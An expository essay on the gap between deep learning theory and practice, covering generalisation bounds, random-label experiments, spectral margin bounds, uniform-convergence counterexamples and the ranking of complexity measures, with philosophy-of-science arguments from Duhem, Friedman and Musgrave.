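# The Gap Between Theory and Practice in Deep Learning: Why Theorems About Simplified Networks Rarely Yield Testable Predictions

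## What does a theorem about a neural network predict?

Deep learning theory is the mathematical study of neural networks, the adjustable functions behind image classifiers, language models and most other current AI systems. It mainly produces theorems. Some put an upper limit on the errors a trained network can make on new data, and others describe how its weights change during training or the solution they reach. However, engineers found most working methods by trial and error, and theorists have usually had to simplify networks heavily to prove anything about them. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021), a book-length attempt to do better, argues that theorists' assumptions are often so unrealistic that their conclusions are irrelevant to the networks people use. In *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, Nguyen (2026) judged that, with a few exceptions, theory could still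 predict only a narrow range of results. Almost all of the theorems are correct, and the reasons they help so little lie in their assumptions and in what counts as a prediction.

### Networks and their training

A neural network is a function f(x; θ) that turns an input x, such as the pixel values of a photograph, into an output, such as one score for each possible label. It works in layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by a table of adjustable numbers, called weights, and passes the results through a simple nonlinear function, often one that replaces every negative number with zero. The depth of a network is its number of layers, and the width of a layer is its number of units, or neurons. θ stands for all the weights, and a large network has billions of them or more.

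Training starts from random weights and a set of examples with known answers. A loss function L(θ) measures how far the network's outputs lie from those answers, and gradient descent lowers the loss by repeating one update:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η ∇L(θ(t))

The gradient ∇L measures how fast the loss rises as each weight increases, so a small step against the gradient lowers the loss. The learning rate η scales the step. In practice, engineers estimate the gradient from a small random batch of examples at each step and often refine the rule in other ways, but theorists mostly analyse the rule without these changes.

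The training error is the share of training examples that the network gets wrong, and the test error is the same share on examples it did not train on. The difference between them is the generalisation gap. Many modern networks are overparameterised, meaning they have far more weights than they need to fit their training examples. Many settings of the weights then fit the data equally well but can give very different outputs on new inputs. Explicit regularisation influences which setting training reaches by adding a penalty to the loss, for instance on the sum of the squared weights. Even without a penalty, training tends to reach some of these settings rather than others, and this tendency is called implicit regularisation. Larger networks tend to generalise better, though classical statistics suggested that larger models should generalise worse. Much of the theory was developed to explain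 this.

Sharpness measures how steeply the loss rises as the weights move away from their current values. Researchers usually take it to be the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which gives the curvature in the most curved direction. For a single weight w with loss λw²/2, the sharpness is λ and the gradient is λw, so each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies w by (1 − ηλ). The weight shrinks towards the minimum at zero if ηλ is between 0 and 2, but swings from side to side by growing amounts if ηλ exceeds 2. Gradient descent on a quadratic loss is therefore stable only while the sharpness is below 2/η, which is 200 for a learning rate of 0.01.

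### The form of a theorem

That little calculation is already a theorem. It has assumptions (a quadratic loss, the plain update rule, a sharpness above 2/η) and a conclusion (the weight diverges). Theorems about deep learning have the same form:

If A₁, …, Aₖ hold, then C is true of Q.

In a theorem about a neural network, the A's are assumptions about the network, the data and the training, and C is a claim about some quantity Q, perhaps the test error or the final weights. One well-known result concerns classifiers that are linear in their inputs. Its assumptions are that a flat boundary can separate the two classes without a mistake, that the loss is the standard logistic one, and that gradient descent runs forever. Q is the direction of the weights, and C is the claim that this direction converges to the one with the largest margin, which puts the boundary as far as possible from the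 nearest examples.

Most of the difficulty sits in the A's. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, survey the simplified settings in which theorists can calculate, here called toy regimes, and a handful of idealisations recur:

| Assumption | In practice | What the theorist gains |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite width | Layers of finite width, often hundreds or thousands of neurons | The neuron population as a whole replaces individual neurons |
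| Vanishing step size ("gradient flow") | A finite learning rate, often as large as training tolerates | A smooth differential equation replaces a series of jumps |
| Infinite training time | A fixed budget of steps | An end point that mathematics can identify |
| Gaussian inputs | Photographs, text, sound | A mean and a covariance describe the inputs completely |
| Separable data | Noisy or ambiguous labels | A perfect fit exists |
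| Linear layers | Nonlinear functions between layers | The network collapses into a product of matrices |

A theorem may need several simplifying assumptions at once. For example, the exact solutions for networks with linear layers typically also assume gradient flow, simple input data and carefully chosen starting weights.

### What a prediction needs

For a theorem to predict something about a real network, its assumptions have to hold closely enough for that network, someone has to be able to measure the quantity it describes, and its conclusion has to give either the direction in which that quantity changes or its size.

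No real network is infinitely wide, and a theorem about the infinite-width limit does not by itself show whether a width of, say, 4,096 is close enough. If all we know is that some deviation tends to zero as the width grows, the deviation at width 4,096 could be any size. A theorem that also gives a rate would bound it. For example, if the deviation is proved to be at most one over the square root of the width, then it is at most 1/64 at width 4,096. Without a rate, someone has to measure the deviation by experiment.

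Deep learning has an advantage over most sciences in measurement. Simon and colleagues point out that researchers can record every weight, gradient and loss value during training, and that the equations of motion are known because people wrote them. But some theorems concern quantities that nobody can compute for a deep network, such as the smallest norm of any weights that fit the data.

The third requirement fails most visibly for generalisation bounds, which are proved upper limits on the generalisation gap. Many classical bounds come from uniform convergence, a technique that limits the gap for every function in a class at once, including functions that training would never find. Stripped of constants and logarithms, such a bound can have the shape

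gap ≤ √(p/n)

where p is the number of weights and n the number of training examples. For a network with 80 million weights and 50,000 training images, the right-hand side is √1,600, or 40. An error rate cannot exceed 1. The bound is true and excludes nothing, and theorists call such a bound vacuous. Bringing it down to 0.1 would take 8 billion images. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, makes the general point that a uniform convergence bound can be valid and still numerically loose for models that fit their training data exactly.

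Nguyen still gives loose bounds some credit because they help explain why more data usually improves generalisation, but they deserve only a little. Quadrupling the data in the example lowers the bound from 40 to 20, but a gap that stayed at 0.05 would satisfy both bounds, and so would a gap that grew. Predicting that the error will follow the trend in the bound therefore adds a conjecture to the theorem. It may be a good conjecture, and an experiment could at least contradict it.

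### The transfer gap

Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *Position*, a paper for ICML, called this general problem the transfer gap, meaning that results proved in idealised settings fail to yield observable predictions for real models. In his account, such theorems shape researchers' intuitions without guiding what they measure, and experiments cannot falsify the claims. A result's external validity, or how well it holds in other settings, stays unknown until somebody tests it.

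In a position paper, Diaz-Rodriguez judges that such theorems "rarely" yield observable predictions, though he offers no count. He also gives counterexamples. The large-margin theorem, for instance, suggests that a real network's margin, suitably normalised, should keep growing after the training error reaches zero. He calls a measurable pattern like this a signature, and wants theorists to specify where to look for it and what trend to expect. Idealised mathematics therefore doesn't in itself rule out testable predictions, and often a theorem could be linked to a measurement but nobody has done so.

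Some theoretical work aims to advance mathematics, statistics or theoretical computer science, and Diaz-Rodriguez accepts that such work does not need to explain present-day models. That seems right. A missing prediction becomes a defect when someone offers the theorem as an explanation of why real networks behave as they do, or as a reason to trust those networks.

### What a failed prediction refutes

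A theorem about a neural network is a conditional statement, so it remains true even if a measurement contradicts a prediction drawn from it. If the conclusion is false of a real network, at least one of the assumptions must be false of that network too, which researchers already knew. The measurement refutes what we can call the application, which is the separate claim that the network satisfies the assumptions closely enough for the conclusion to hold approximately.

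A theorem's conclusion can be true even when its assumptions are false, so listing its unrealistic assumptions does not show that it is useless. *Post-Workshop Report on Science meets Engineering in Deep Learning, NeurIPS 2019, Vancouver* (2020) reported from a discussion among researchers that, without the restrictive assumptions, a result may no longer hold, or the phenomenon may hold in many more cases than anyone has proved.

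A failed application also doesn't show which assumption is wrong. The French physicist Pierre Duhem illustrated this problem in *Physical Theory and Experiment* with a measurement of the speed of light. Newton and his followers held that light consists of tiny projectiles, and their theory implied that light travels faster in water than in air. Léon Foucault found that it travels more slowly. Many concluded that the projectile theory was wrong. Duhem replied that the prediction depended on a group of hypotheses, including assumptions about how water and air act on the projectiles. The experiment showed only that the group contained at least one error, so a physicist could have kept the projectiles and changed another assumption.

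If a theorist derives a training curve by assuming infinite width, vanishing steps and Gaussian inputs, and a real network trained on photographs departs from it, the cause could be the finite width, the finite steps, the photographs or a combination of these. The measurement also relies on assumptions. An estimate of the test error, for instance, assumes that the test examples come from the same source as the inputs the claim is about.

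Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who has to diagnose a living body as a whole, rather than a watchmaker, who can take a watch apart and examine each wheel. Deep learning researchers are in a better position than Duhem's physicist because they can change one thing at a time, for example by doubling the width, cutting the learning rate to a quarter, or training the same network on Gaussian noise. They still cannot make the width infinite, and an assumption that is harmless by itself may do harm in combination with another. But finding which assumption made a prediction fail is more a practical problem for them than a logical barrier.

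### When unrealistic assumptions matter

Economists have argued about unrealistic assumptions for longer than deep learning theorists have. In *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, Friedman (1953) claimed that "the more significant the theory, the more unrealistic the assumptions", because an important theory explains much by little and so has to leave out nearly everything. He argued that the only sensible test of a theory's assumptions is whether its predictions are accurate enough for the purpose at hand.

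His example was the law of falling bodies, s = ½gt², which physicists derive for a vacuum. The formula works well for a compact ball dropped from a roof, even though air pressure is about 15 pounds per square inch, but it fails badly for a feather in the same air. Whether 15 is "close to zero" depends on what is falling and how far.

Step size in gradient descent behaves this way, because whether a learning rate is small depends on the sharpness. Under gradient flow, the single weight of the earlier example shrinks by a factor of e^(−ηλ) in the time that one real update takes, while the real update multiplies it by 1 − ηλ. With a learning rate η of 0.01 and a sharpness λ of 1, the two agree closely: after a hundred updates the weight is 0.366 of its starting value, against 0.368 under the flow. If the sharpness rises to 210 at the same learning rate, the flow predicts a fast decline to zero,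 but the real weight flips sign and grows in magnitude by a tenth at every step.

Theorists who want to excuse an infinite width can appeal to Friedman, but his defence has conditions. It covers theories that make accurate predictions, so it offers nothing to a theorem that makes none. Friedman also held that specifying where a formula works is an essential part of the hypothesis, and he noted that unrealistic assumptions do not by themselves guarantee a significant theory. (How far the essay adds up to one position is disputable. Mäki, in *Unrealistic assumptions and unnecessary confusions*, finds in it a pool of ambiguous and inconsistent ingredients from which readers can assemble several.)

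The philosopher Alan Musgrave (1981), in *‘Unreal Assumptions’ in Economic Theory*, argued that Friedman had conflated three kinds of assumption and that his dictum is false of all of them. A negligibility assumption states that some factor has too small an effect to matter. A domain assumption restricts the theory to cases in which the factor is absent. A heuristic assumption leaves the factor out to simplify the reasoning, and the theorist intends to restore it later. *Controversies on the Empirical Significance of Auxiliary Assumptions* (Caamaño Alegre, 2020) retells Musgrave's example of an economist who writes "assume that the budget is balanced." The economist may mean that an imbalance makes no detectable difference, that what follows holds only for balanced budgets, or that a later chapter will cover unbalanced ones. The evidence that would count against the assumption depends on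 which of these the economist means.

Deep learning has all three. The vanishing step size is usually a negligibility assumption, because the theorist expects real training to stay close to the smooth flow. Simon and colleagues describe a broader, related belief. Their Discretization Hypothesis holds that practical networks are noisy, finite approximations to infinite ones, much as a computer's grid approximates a continuous fluid. They admit that nobody has yet made it precise or proved it. It is a little weaker than a negligibility assumption, since it allows finite size to reduce performance somewhat. Researchers can check a negligibility assumption by varying the neglected factor and seeing whether Q changes.

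Separability is a domain assumption in the large-margin theorem, meaning that the theorem applies only to data the classifier can fit perfectly. One can check whether the assumption holds by examining the particular network and its data. It fails for a language model trained on web text, because the same opening words continue differently in different documents, so no setting of the weights can predict every continuation with certainty. A theorem with a narrow domain may be correct within it, but the narrower the domain, the fewer real networks can test the theorem, and on Musgrave's view that makes the theory less significant.

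Linear layers are a heuristic assumption. Theorists know that real networks contain nonlinear functions, but they drop them because the training of the simplified network then becomes solvable. The solution shows the network learning the components of a task one after another, strongest first, and theorists hope this pattern will survive when the nonlinearity returns. Simon and colleagues report that nonlinear networks do often learn simpler functions before more complex ones, which gives that hope some support from observation. They find no unified framework that would prove it, only many solvable nonlinear models that each capture part of the behaviour. Newton's treatment of the planets remains the model of a successful heuristic assumption, since he began by ignoring their pull on one another and later put it back.

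Musgrave conjectured that a negligibility assumption may turn, under criticism, into a domain assumption and then into a merely heuristic one, without anyone noticing. The assumption of infinite width could change in this way. A theorist may begin by treating real networks as wide enough for their width to make no difference. If experiments contradict that, the theorist can restrict the theorem to the "lazy" regime, in which a network's internal representations barely move during training. Zhao notes that a theorem for that regime may explain why training converges at large width and still leave feature learning, the change in those representations, unexplained. If few networks of interest turn out to be lazy, the theorist can then treat infinite width as a starting point, to be corrected later for finite width. The theorem and its proof stay the same throughout, but by the last stage no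 measurement on an existing network counts against the theorem.

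## Do margin bounds improve when the network does?

The bound of 40 in the earlier example uses a crude measure of complexity, the number of weights. In 2016 a simple experiment ruled out a large family of subtler measures that might have done better. Theorists then turned to bounds that use the trained weights and the margin, which are at least larger for networks that have only memorised their data. But these bounds got worse when researchers gave the networks more data, even though the networks improved.

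### Random labels

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, 50,000 of them for training. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained several networks on it, then trained them again with the same settings after replacing every training label with a random one. Random labels have no connection to the pictures, so a network can only fit them by memorising them. The networks did so almost perfectly. Without explicit regularisation, the accuracies were:

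| Network | Weights | True labels: training | True labels: test | Random labels: training | Random labels: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 100% | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 100% | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 | 1,735,178 | 100% | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| One hidden layer of 512 | 1,209,866 | 100% | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

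On ImageNet, a much larger collection with a thousand classes, a network fitted 95.2% of about a million random labels without being tuned for the task. Networks also fitted images of Gaussian noise. Memorising took only 1.5 to 3.5 times as long as ordinary training, according to *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, an essay whose author admits the title exaggerates.

A bound that depends only on the architecture and the number of examples, and holds for any data, has the same value for the runs with true and random labels. The Inception network's generalisation gap was 0.90 with random labels, so the bound must be at least 0.90 for both runs, even though the gap with true labels was 0.14. A better proof can't reduce the bound below 0.90, because a smaller value would be false for random labels.

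This argument applies to all the classical measures of complexity. The VC dimension of a class of functions is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Rademacher complexity measures how well the class can fit random labels on the given inputs, so Zhang and colleagues had more or less measured it directly, and concluded it was close to its maximum of 1. Uniform stability measures how much the outcome of training can change when someone swaps a single example. It doesn't depend on the labels, so it is the same in both runs. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, explain that the classical theory provides guarantees for classes of limited capacity, and stronger ones for smaller classes. It therefore provides no useful guarantee for a class that can fit anything.

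Explicit regularisation doesn't fix the argument by shrinking the class. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, raised the Inception network's test accuracy only from 85.75% to 86.03%. But the runs with and without it end with different weights, so a bound that uses the weights could give a different number for each.

### The spectral bound

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, proved a bound of this kind. Take a network with weight matrices W₁, …, W_d. With high probability over the draw of the n training examples,

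test error ≤ (share of training examples with margin at most γ) + C ‖X‖ R ln(h) / (γn) + (a sampling term of order 1/√n)

where

R = (∏ᵢ ρᵢ‖Wᵢ‖) × (Σᵢ (‖Wᵢ − Mᵢ‖₂,₁ / ‖Wᵢ‖)^(2/3))^(3/2)

C stands for a constant and some logarithms that the theorem leaves unspecified. The inequality holds for every γ and every setting of the weights at once, so it applies to the weights that training found. It is still a uniform convergence bound, but the limit it gives depends on the network.

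The first term is a stricter version of the training error. The margin of an example is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, and this term counts every example that the network gets wrong or gets right by a margin of at most γ. Whoever applies the bound can choose γ, and a larger γ increases the first term but decreases the second.

In R, the spectral norm ‖Wᵢ‖ is the largest factor by which layer i can stretch any vector, and ρᵢ is the corresponding factor for the nonlinear function after it (1 for the function that replaces negative numbers with zero). The product of these factors over all layers limits how far the output can move when the input moves by one unit. For example, five layers that each stretch by at most 2 can together stretch by at most 32. If the product is small, the output cannot change sharply between neighbouring inputs.

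The second factor of R measures how much of each matrix is in use. Mᵢ is a reference matrix that the theorist fixes before seeing the data, often zero. The norm ‖·‖₂,₁ adds up the distances between each neuron's incoming weights and their reference values. With a zero reference, a matrix with one active neuron has a ratio of 1, while the identity matrix of width 1,024, which passes its input on unchanged, has a ratio of 1,024. For architectures designed to pass their input on, Bartlett and colleagues suggest using the identity as the reference, which makes the ratio for an identity layer zero. The unusual exponents come from how the proof divides an error allowance among the layers.

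‖X‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared lengths of the inputs. If no input is longer than B, then ‖X‖ is at most B√n, and the main term becomes BR/(γ√n) up to logarithms. The width h (strictly, the largest dimension of any layer) appears explicitly only inside a logarithm, which was a large improvement on bounds based on the number of weights.

Dividing by γ is essential. Multiplying the last weight matrix by ten makes every score and margin ten times larger but doesn't change how the network classifies any input. R also grows tenfold, so R/γ stays the same. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) points out that a bound using the margin without such a normalisation would not be valid, because anyone could shrink the bound by rescaling the weights.

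The proof also relies on the margin. If a network classifies every training example with margin γ, any other network whose scores differ from the first network's by less than γ/2 gives the same answers on those examples. The proof can therefore treat all networks within some such tolerance as one and count how many distinguishable networks remain. It counts layer by layer, and the spectral norms multiply because later layers amplify the errors made in earlier ones.

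Bartlett and colleagues tested the bound on AlexNet with plain gradient descent and no regularisation. The raw margins looked much the same for true and random labels, but after division by R, the margins for random labels were clearly smaller, as they should be. The product of spectral norms kept growing during training after the generalisation gap had levelled off, but dividing it by the margin removed the growth. MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that almost any method can classify, had much larger normalised margins than CIFAR-10. So the bound varied with the difficulty of the task, and it passed the test that earlier bounds had failed. These comparisons varied the labels, images, training length and weight decay, but not the number of training examples for a given task.

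### More data, larger bounds

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, varied the amount of training data. They trained networks of 5 layers and width 1,024 on MNIST, with a batch size of 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, and stopped once 99% of the training examples had a margin of at least 10. This stopping rule makes runs with different amounts of data comparable and allows γ to be set to 10 in every bound.

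The test error fell as n^(−0.43), where n is the number of training examples. The spectral bound and a closely related bound by Neyshabur and colleagues grew at least as fast as n^(0.68). With 16 times as much data, the error falls about 3.3-fold, while the bounds rise about 6.6-fold or more. Someone who used either bound to decide whether to collect more data would have wrongly decided against it.

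The growth comes from the weights. The product of the spectral norms grew in proportion to n, and the distance of the weights from their starting values grew at least as n^(0.4). Because the norms multiply, a modest change in each layer is enough: if each of five spectral norms grows 1.74-fold, the product grows 16-fold. A rough calculation for the relative by Neyshabur and colleagues, which multiplies the product by the distance travelled relative to each layer's norm, comes close to the measured exponent. If the layers shared the growth equally, each norm would grow as n^(0.2), so the relative distance would grow as n^(0.4 − 0.2), or n^(0.2). The numerator then grows as n^(1.2), and dividing by √n leaves n^(0.7). (In fact the first layer grew fastest.)

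The theorem still holds for each n, but it was a mistake to read its formula as a trend. With √n in the denominator, the bound falls as data accumulate only if the numerator stays roughly constant. It does in the classical bounds, because the class is fixed before anyone collects data, so even the hopelessly loose parameter-counting bound shrinks as n grows. When theorists replaced the number of weights with norms of the trained weights, the numerator became an outcome of training and could depend on n. Ignoring that dependence was, in Musgrave's terms, a negligibility assumption, though nobody had written it down, and checking it took only a small network and one of the easiest data sets in the field. According to Nagarajan and Kolter, earlier studies of these norms had not explicitly examined their dependence on n, although some of the published plots showed an increase.

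The wrong sign isn't universal. Nagarajan and Kolter repeated the measurements in other settings, and with larger batches or a shallower network the bounds do fall, though too slowly:

| Setting | Bound | Test error | Effect of 16 times more data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 layers, batch size 1 | n^(0.68) or faster | n^(−0.43) | Bound up 6.6-fold, error down 3.3-fold |
| Batch size 32 | n^(−0.23) | n^(−0.44) | Bound down 1.9-fold, error down 3.4-fold |
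| One hidden layer of 50,000 | n^(−0.066) | n^(−0.35) | Bound down 1.2-fold, error down 2.6-fold |

The bounds still grew with n when the width changed, as n^(0.94) at width 128 and as n^(0.79) at width 2,000. A more generous choice of γ, the median training margin, didn't help either. It makes the first term of the bound 0.5, so the bound can guarantee at most 50% accuracy, and the second term still grew as n^(0.48). With 16,384 training examples, smaller batches slightly lowered the test error but raised the bounds by about two orders of magnitude. Nagarajan and Kolter suspect that small batches add noise to the weights, which increases the norms without harming the classifier.

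A blog post on the site of Locus Lab repeats the experiment on artificial data with a network of 1,000 hidden units. Three norm-based bounds rose and the test error fell as the training set grew from 256 to 16,384 examples. The authors conclude that the bounds give the false impression of a network that simply memorises each new example. (Large comparisons of complexity measures later varied many other settings in the same spirit.)

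### A linear model in which uniform convergence must fail

Nagarajan and Kolter proved that bounds based on uniform convergence can fail even when the class contains only the classifiers that training actually produces. That is the most favourable class possible, so in some cases neither a smaller class nor a better norm can fix the bound.

Their simplest example is a linear classifier. Each input has a few signal coordinates and a much larger number D of noise coordinates. The signal coordinates equal 2yu, where y is the example's label (+1 or −1) and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n. The noise coordinates are independent Gaussian noise with variance 32/D, so the noise vector's squared length is about 32. The weights start at zero, and the algorithm takes one gradient step of size 1 for each of the n training examples. The final signal weights equal 2nu, and the final noise weights equal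 the sum of the training examples' noise vectors, each multiplied by its example's label.

The classifier is right when y times its output is positive. The signal always contributes 2nu · 2u = 4 to that product, so the noise decides the rest:

- On a new example, the noise is unrelated to the noise in the weights and contributes something of typical size 32√(n/D). If D is 10,000 times n, that is 0.32, and the total stays close to 4. The classifier is almost always right.
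- On a training example, the weights contain that example's own noise, which contributes about 32. The total is about 36.
- Now reverse the noise of a training example and leave its signal and label alone. The contribution becomes −32 and the total −28, so the classifier is wrong.

The classifier therefore has a test error close to zero but misclassifies every example in the training set with reversed noise. Gaussian noise is symmetric, so the reversed set is exactly as probable as the original and can't be dismissed as a rare exception.

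Uniform convergence allows us to set aside a small fraction δ of training sets as unlucky. On each remaining set, every classifier in the class must have an error close to its test error. Suppose we set aside a quarter. At most another quarter lose their reversed partner, so at least half of all training sets remain along with their partners. Training on nearly any of these gives a classifier with a test error below some tiny ε but an error of 1 on the reversed partner, which we also kept. The bound has to cover that difference, so it is at least 1 − ε, although the true generalisation gap is at most ε.

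Each classifier has its own bad data set, but the technique allows only one list of excluded data sets for all classifiers. Shrinking the class further doesn't help, because every classifier left in it already generalises well.

Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge that their proof covers only two-sided bounds, which limit the absolute difference between training and test error. On the reversed set, the classifier does worse than on new data, which is the harmless direction. A one-sided bound would limit only how far the test error exceeds the training error. If the class contains only classifiers with a test error below ε, that excess cannot be more than ε on any data set, so this kind of one-sided bound cannot fail. But selecting classifiers by their test error assumes what the bound was supposed to prove. Nagarajan and Kolter knew of no easy way to make the existing tools purely one-sided.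 They also showed that PAC-Bayesian bounds, which cover a random choice of network and are usually one-sided, become nearly vacuous in their examples.

### Two spheres

A linear model with purpose-built noise is a toy case, and a neural network might behave differently. Nagarajan and Kolter also tested a case closer to practice, using two classes of points spread evenly over two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 100,000 units on n examples, with n between about 4,000 and 65,000. They used a batch size of 64 and again trained until 99% of the examples had a margin of 10. The test error fell roughly as n^(−0.5).

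They then moved each training point straight across to the other sphere and swapped its label. The new set is as probable as the old one because both classes are spread evenly over their spheres. The network misclassified every point in the new set, even when there were about 60,000 of them.

Two-dimensional slices through the decision boundary suggest why. Near a training point, the boundary bulges far enough to misclassify the corresponding point on the other sphere, which is only 0.1 away. Two random points on a unit sphere in 1,000 dimensions are typically about 1.4 apart, so new examples almost never land in a bulge. Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that deep networks in general learn a boundary that is simple on a large scale but has tiny irregularities around the training data. These irregularities make uniform convergence fail but hardly affect the test error.

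This is decent evidence that the failure isn't confined to linear models or to a batch size of 1. That it extends to networks trained on photographs remains a conjecture. The argument requires a second data set that is as probable as the first and that the network gets wrong, and it's hard to see how anyone would construct one from photographs. Nagarajan and Kolter also leave open whether uniform convergence might work for networks trained with weight decay. Engineers use weight decay, but networks generalise nearly as well without it, so a theory that depended on it would leave most of their generalisation unexplained.

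### In defence of uniform convergence

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, accept the failure and propose a way around it. They apply the technique to a substitute Q that resembles the trained classifier but depends less on the details of the training set. The generalisation gap of the trained classifier f then splits, on average, into three parts:

gap of f = [test error of f − test error of Q] + [gap of Q] + [training error of Q − training error of f]

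Uniform convergence is only needed for the middle part. In one of their examples, each input is a string of zeros and ones, and the classifier is right everywhere except on the exact opposites of its training inputs. With 40-bit strings and 1,000 training examples, its test error is below one in a billion. But it misclassifies every one of those opposites, so a uniform bound over the learned classifiers is close to 1. To build Q, Negrea and colleagues keep part of each training string and redraw the rest at random. If they redraw 20 of the 40 bits, their theorem limits the original classifier's average gap to about 0.007.

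Their other example is linear regression with more features than data points. Q is the solution that training would have reached with noise-free labels. Uniform convergence works for Q under suitable conditions on the features, but the remaining parts don't vanish as the data grow, and other arguments have to control them. Negrea and colleagues say the result divides generalisation into a portion that uniform convergence explains and a portion that it does not. That seems a fair assessment of their defence, which also depends on finding a good Q, and nobody has noise-free labels for real photographs.

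*On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning* (2020) preserves more of the original idea, in a linear regression model. It compares only predictors that fit the training data exactly and whose norm is at most α times the smallest possible. In the limit, the worst of these has a test loss of α² times the best achievable loss, so the predictor of smallest norm (α = 1) is optimal. The reversed data sets no longer matter, because every predictor in the comparison fits the actual training set.

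### Bounds since 2025

Recent work has not resolved the doubts about norm-based bounds. *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (2026) describes uniform convergence bounds, including spectral bounds, as vacuous at practical scale. In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) list negative results alongside some positive indications and consider it still unclear whether explanations of this type apply to practical networks.

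Some of the positive indications come from bounds that depend on how probable a solution was before training rather than on the size of the class. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) recommends these for large networks. The theorist assigns a probability to every possible solution in advance, and the bound loosens as the solution's improbability, measured in bits, increases. A network with a short description then gets a good bound even if it belongs to an enormous class. This could fail in cases like the linear example, where the noise weights record every training example and have no short description. The usefulness of these bounds therefore depends largely on whether real networks contain many such weights, and on whether a bound for a compressed copy counts as an explanation of the original.

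Another line of work keeps uniform convergence but applies it only to the weights that training passes through. Leroux, Marcus and Roger (2026), in *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds*, find that almost all of these bounds share one form:

gap ≲ √((complexity of the path + dependence on the data + log(1/ζ)) / n)

where ζ is the permitted probability of failure. For practical training methods the dependence term is intractable, and the newest bounds replace it with an assumption that training is stable. The survey credits Nagarajan and Kolter with proving that any uniform bound over a fixed set must be vacuous in deep learning, which overstates a theorem about constructed examples. Their measurements are more relevant here. A path that ends far from its starting point is at least that long, and in the MNIST networks this distance grew with n. The newer bounds describe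 the path by its fractal dimension or its topology, which need not grow with its length, so n in the denominator again promises an improvement only if someone measures how these numerators change with more data.

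## Does any complexity measure predict which network generalises better?

A bound that is far too large might still be larger for whichever of two networks generalises worse. It would then help someone choose between them and suggest that the theorist had found a quantity that matters. Researchers have proposed dozens of such quantities, called complexity measures. Each is computed from a trained network and should rise with its generalisation gap. Some come from bounds, and others, such as sharpness, come mostly from observation. Since 2019 several groups have trained large collections of networks to test which measures rank them correctly, and the results depend heavily on the collection.

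### Ranking networks

The usual score is Kendall's τ. We train m networks, record a measure μ and a generalisation gap g for each, and compare every pair:

τ = (1 / (m(m − 1))) Σ sign(μᵢ − μⱼ) · sign(gᵢ − gⱼ), summed over all i ≠ j

τ is the average score over all pairs of networks. A pair scores +1 if the network with the larger measure also has the larger gap, and −1 if it has the smaller gap. Perfect agreement gives 1, a reversed ranking gives −1, and an unrelated measure gives about 0. For example, networks A, B and C might have measures of 10, 20 and 30 and gaps of 0.05, 0.12 and 0.09. The measure ranks A–B and A–C correctly and B–C incorrectly, so τ is (1 + 1 − 1)/3, or 1/3. Without ties, the share of correctly ranked pairs is (1 + τ)/2, which is two thirds here. Only the order matters, so a bound with a missing constant can still score 1.

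Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) applied this test to about 40 measures in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*. They varied seven hyperparameters (settings chosen before training): batch size, dropout (randomly switching off neurons during training), learning rate, depth, weight decay, width and optimiser (the version of the update rule). Three values for each gave 3⁷ = 2,187 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. Repeat runs and a second data set, of photographed house numbers, brought the total to more than 10,000. The researchers stopped every run at about the same training loss, because otherwise the loss itself would have predicted much of the ranking.

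| Measure | τ over all networks | Average over hyperparameters |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral bound | −0.537 | −0.434 |
| Distance from the starting weights | −0.263 | −0.341 |
| Number of weights | −0.175 | −0.154 |
| Inverse margin | 0.124 | 0.121 |
| Variance of the gradients at the end of training | 0.311 | 0.292 |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.311 |
| Sharpness, relative to the size of each weight | 0.484 | 0.516 |

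The path norm multiplies the weights along every route from an input to an output, squares the products, adds them up and takes the root. The sharpness measure in the last row depends on how large a worst-case change to the weights, relative to their size, a network tolerates before its training error reaches 10%. The less it tolerates, the larger the measure. (An appendix table gives the inverse margin the opposite sign. The main text's version fits better with the closely related measures.)

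The spectral bound ranked only about 23% of pairs correctly, far below the 50% expected by chance. It multiplies one factor per layer and therefore tends to grow with depth, while the deeper networks in this collection generalised better. When only the depth varied, its τ was −0.908. Reversing its ranking would have given a higher overall τ than the best sharpness measure achieved. But most of that predictive power came from the bound's correlation with depth, and under the theory behind it, a larger value should mean worse generalisation.

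### What the averages are for

A measure can score well by capturing a single hyperparameter. Jiang and colleagues imagine one that captures a network's depth perfectly but ranks networks of equal depth at random. On their collection it would reach a τ of 0.362, almost as high as the path norm's 0.373.

The last column of the table is meant to detect this. Jiang and colleagues hold six hyperparameters fixed, vary the seventh, and compute τ for the three resulting networks. They average τ over all 729 settings of the other six, and then over the seven hyperparameters. The imaginary depth measure drops to 0.11, because it can do well on only one of the seven, but the path norm still scores 0.311. The best sharpness measure scores higher still, and its score is positive for every hyperparameter, though only 0.148 for dropout.

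This doesn't remove the problem entirely, because even when only the learning rate varies, a higher rate might reduce both the sharpness and the generalisation gap without either affecting the other. Jiang and colleagues call their average only a small step towards finding causes, and note that their networks were small image classifiers.

### The worst case

Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues objected to averaging altogether (*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, 2020). An average score can hide the fact that a measure is reliably wrong about one kind of change, if it is right about nearly everything else. They argue that a satisfying theory must do more than predict well on average.

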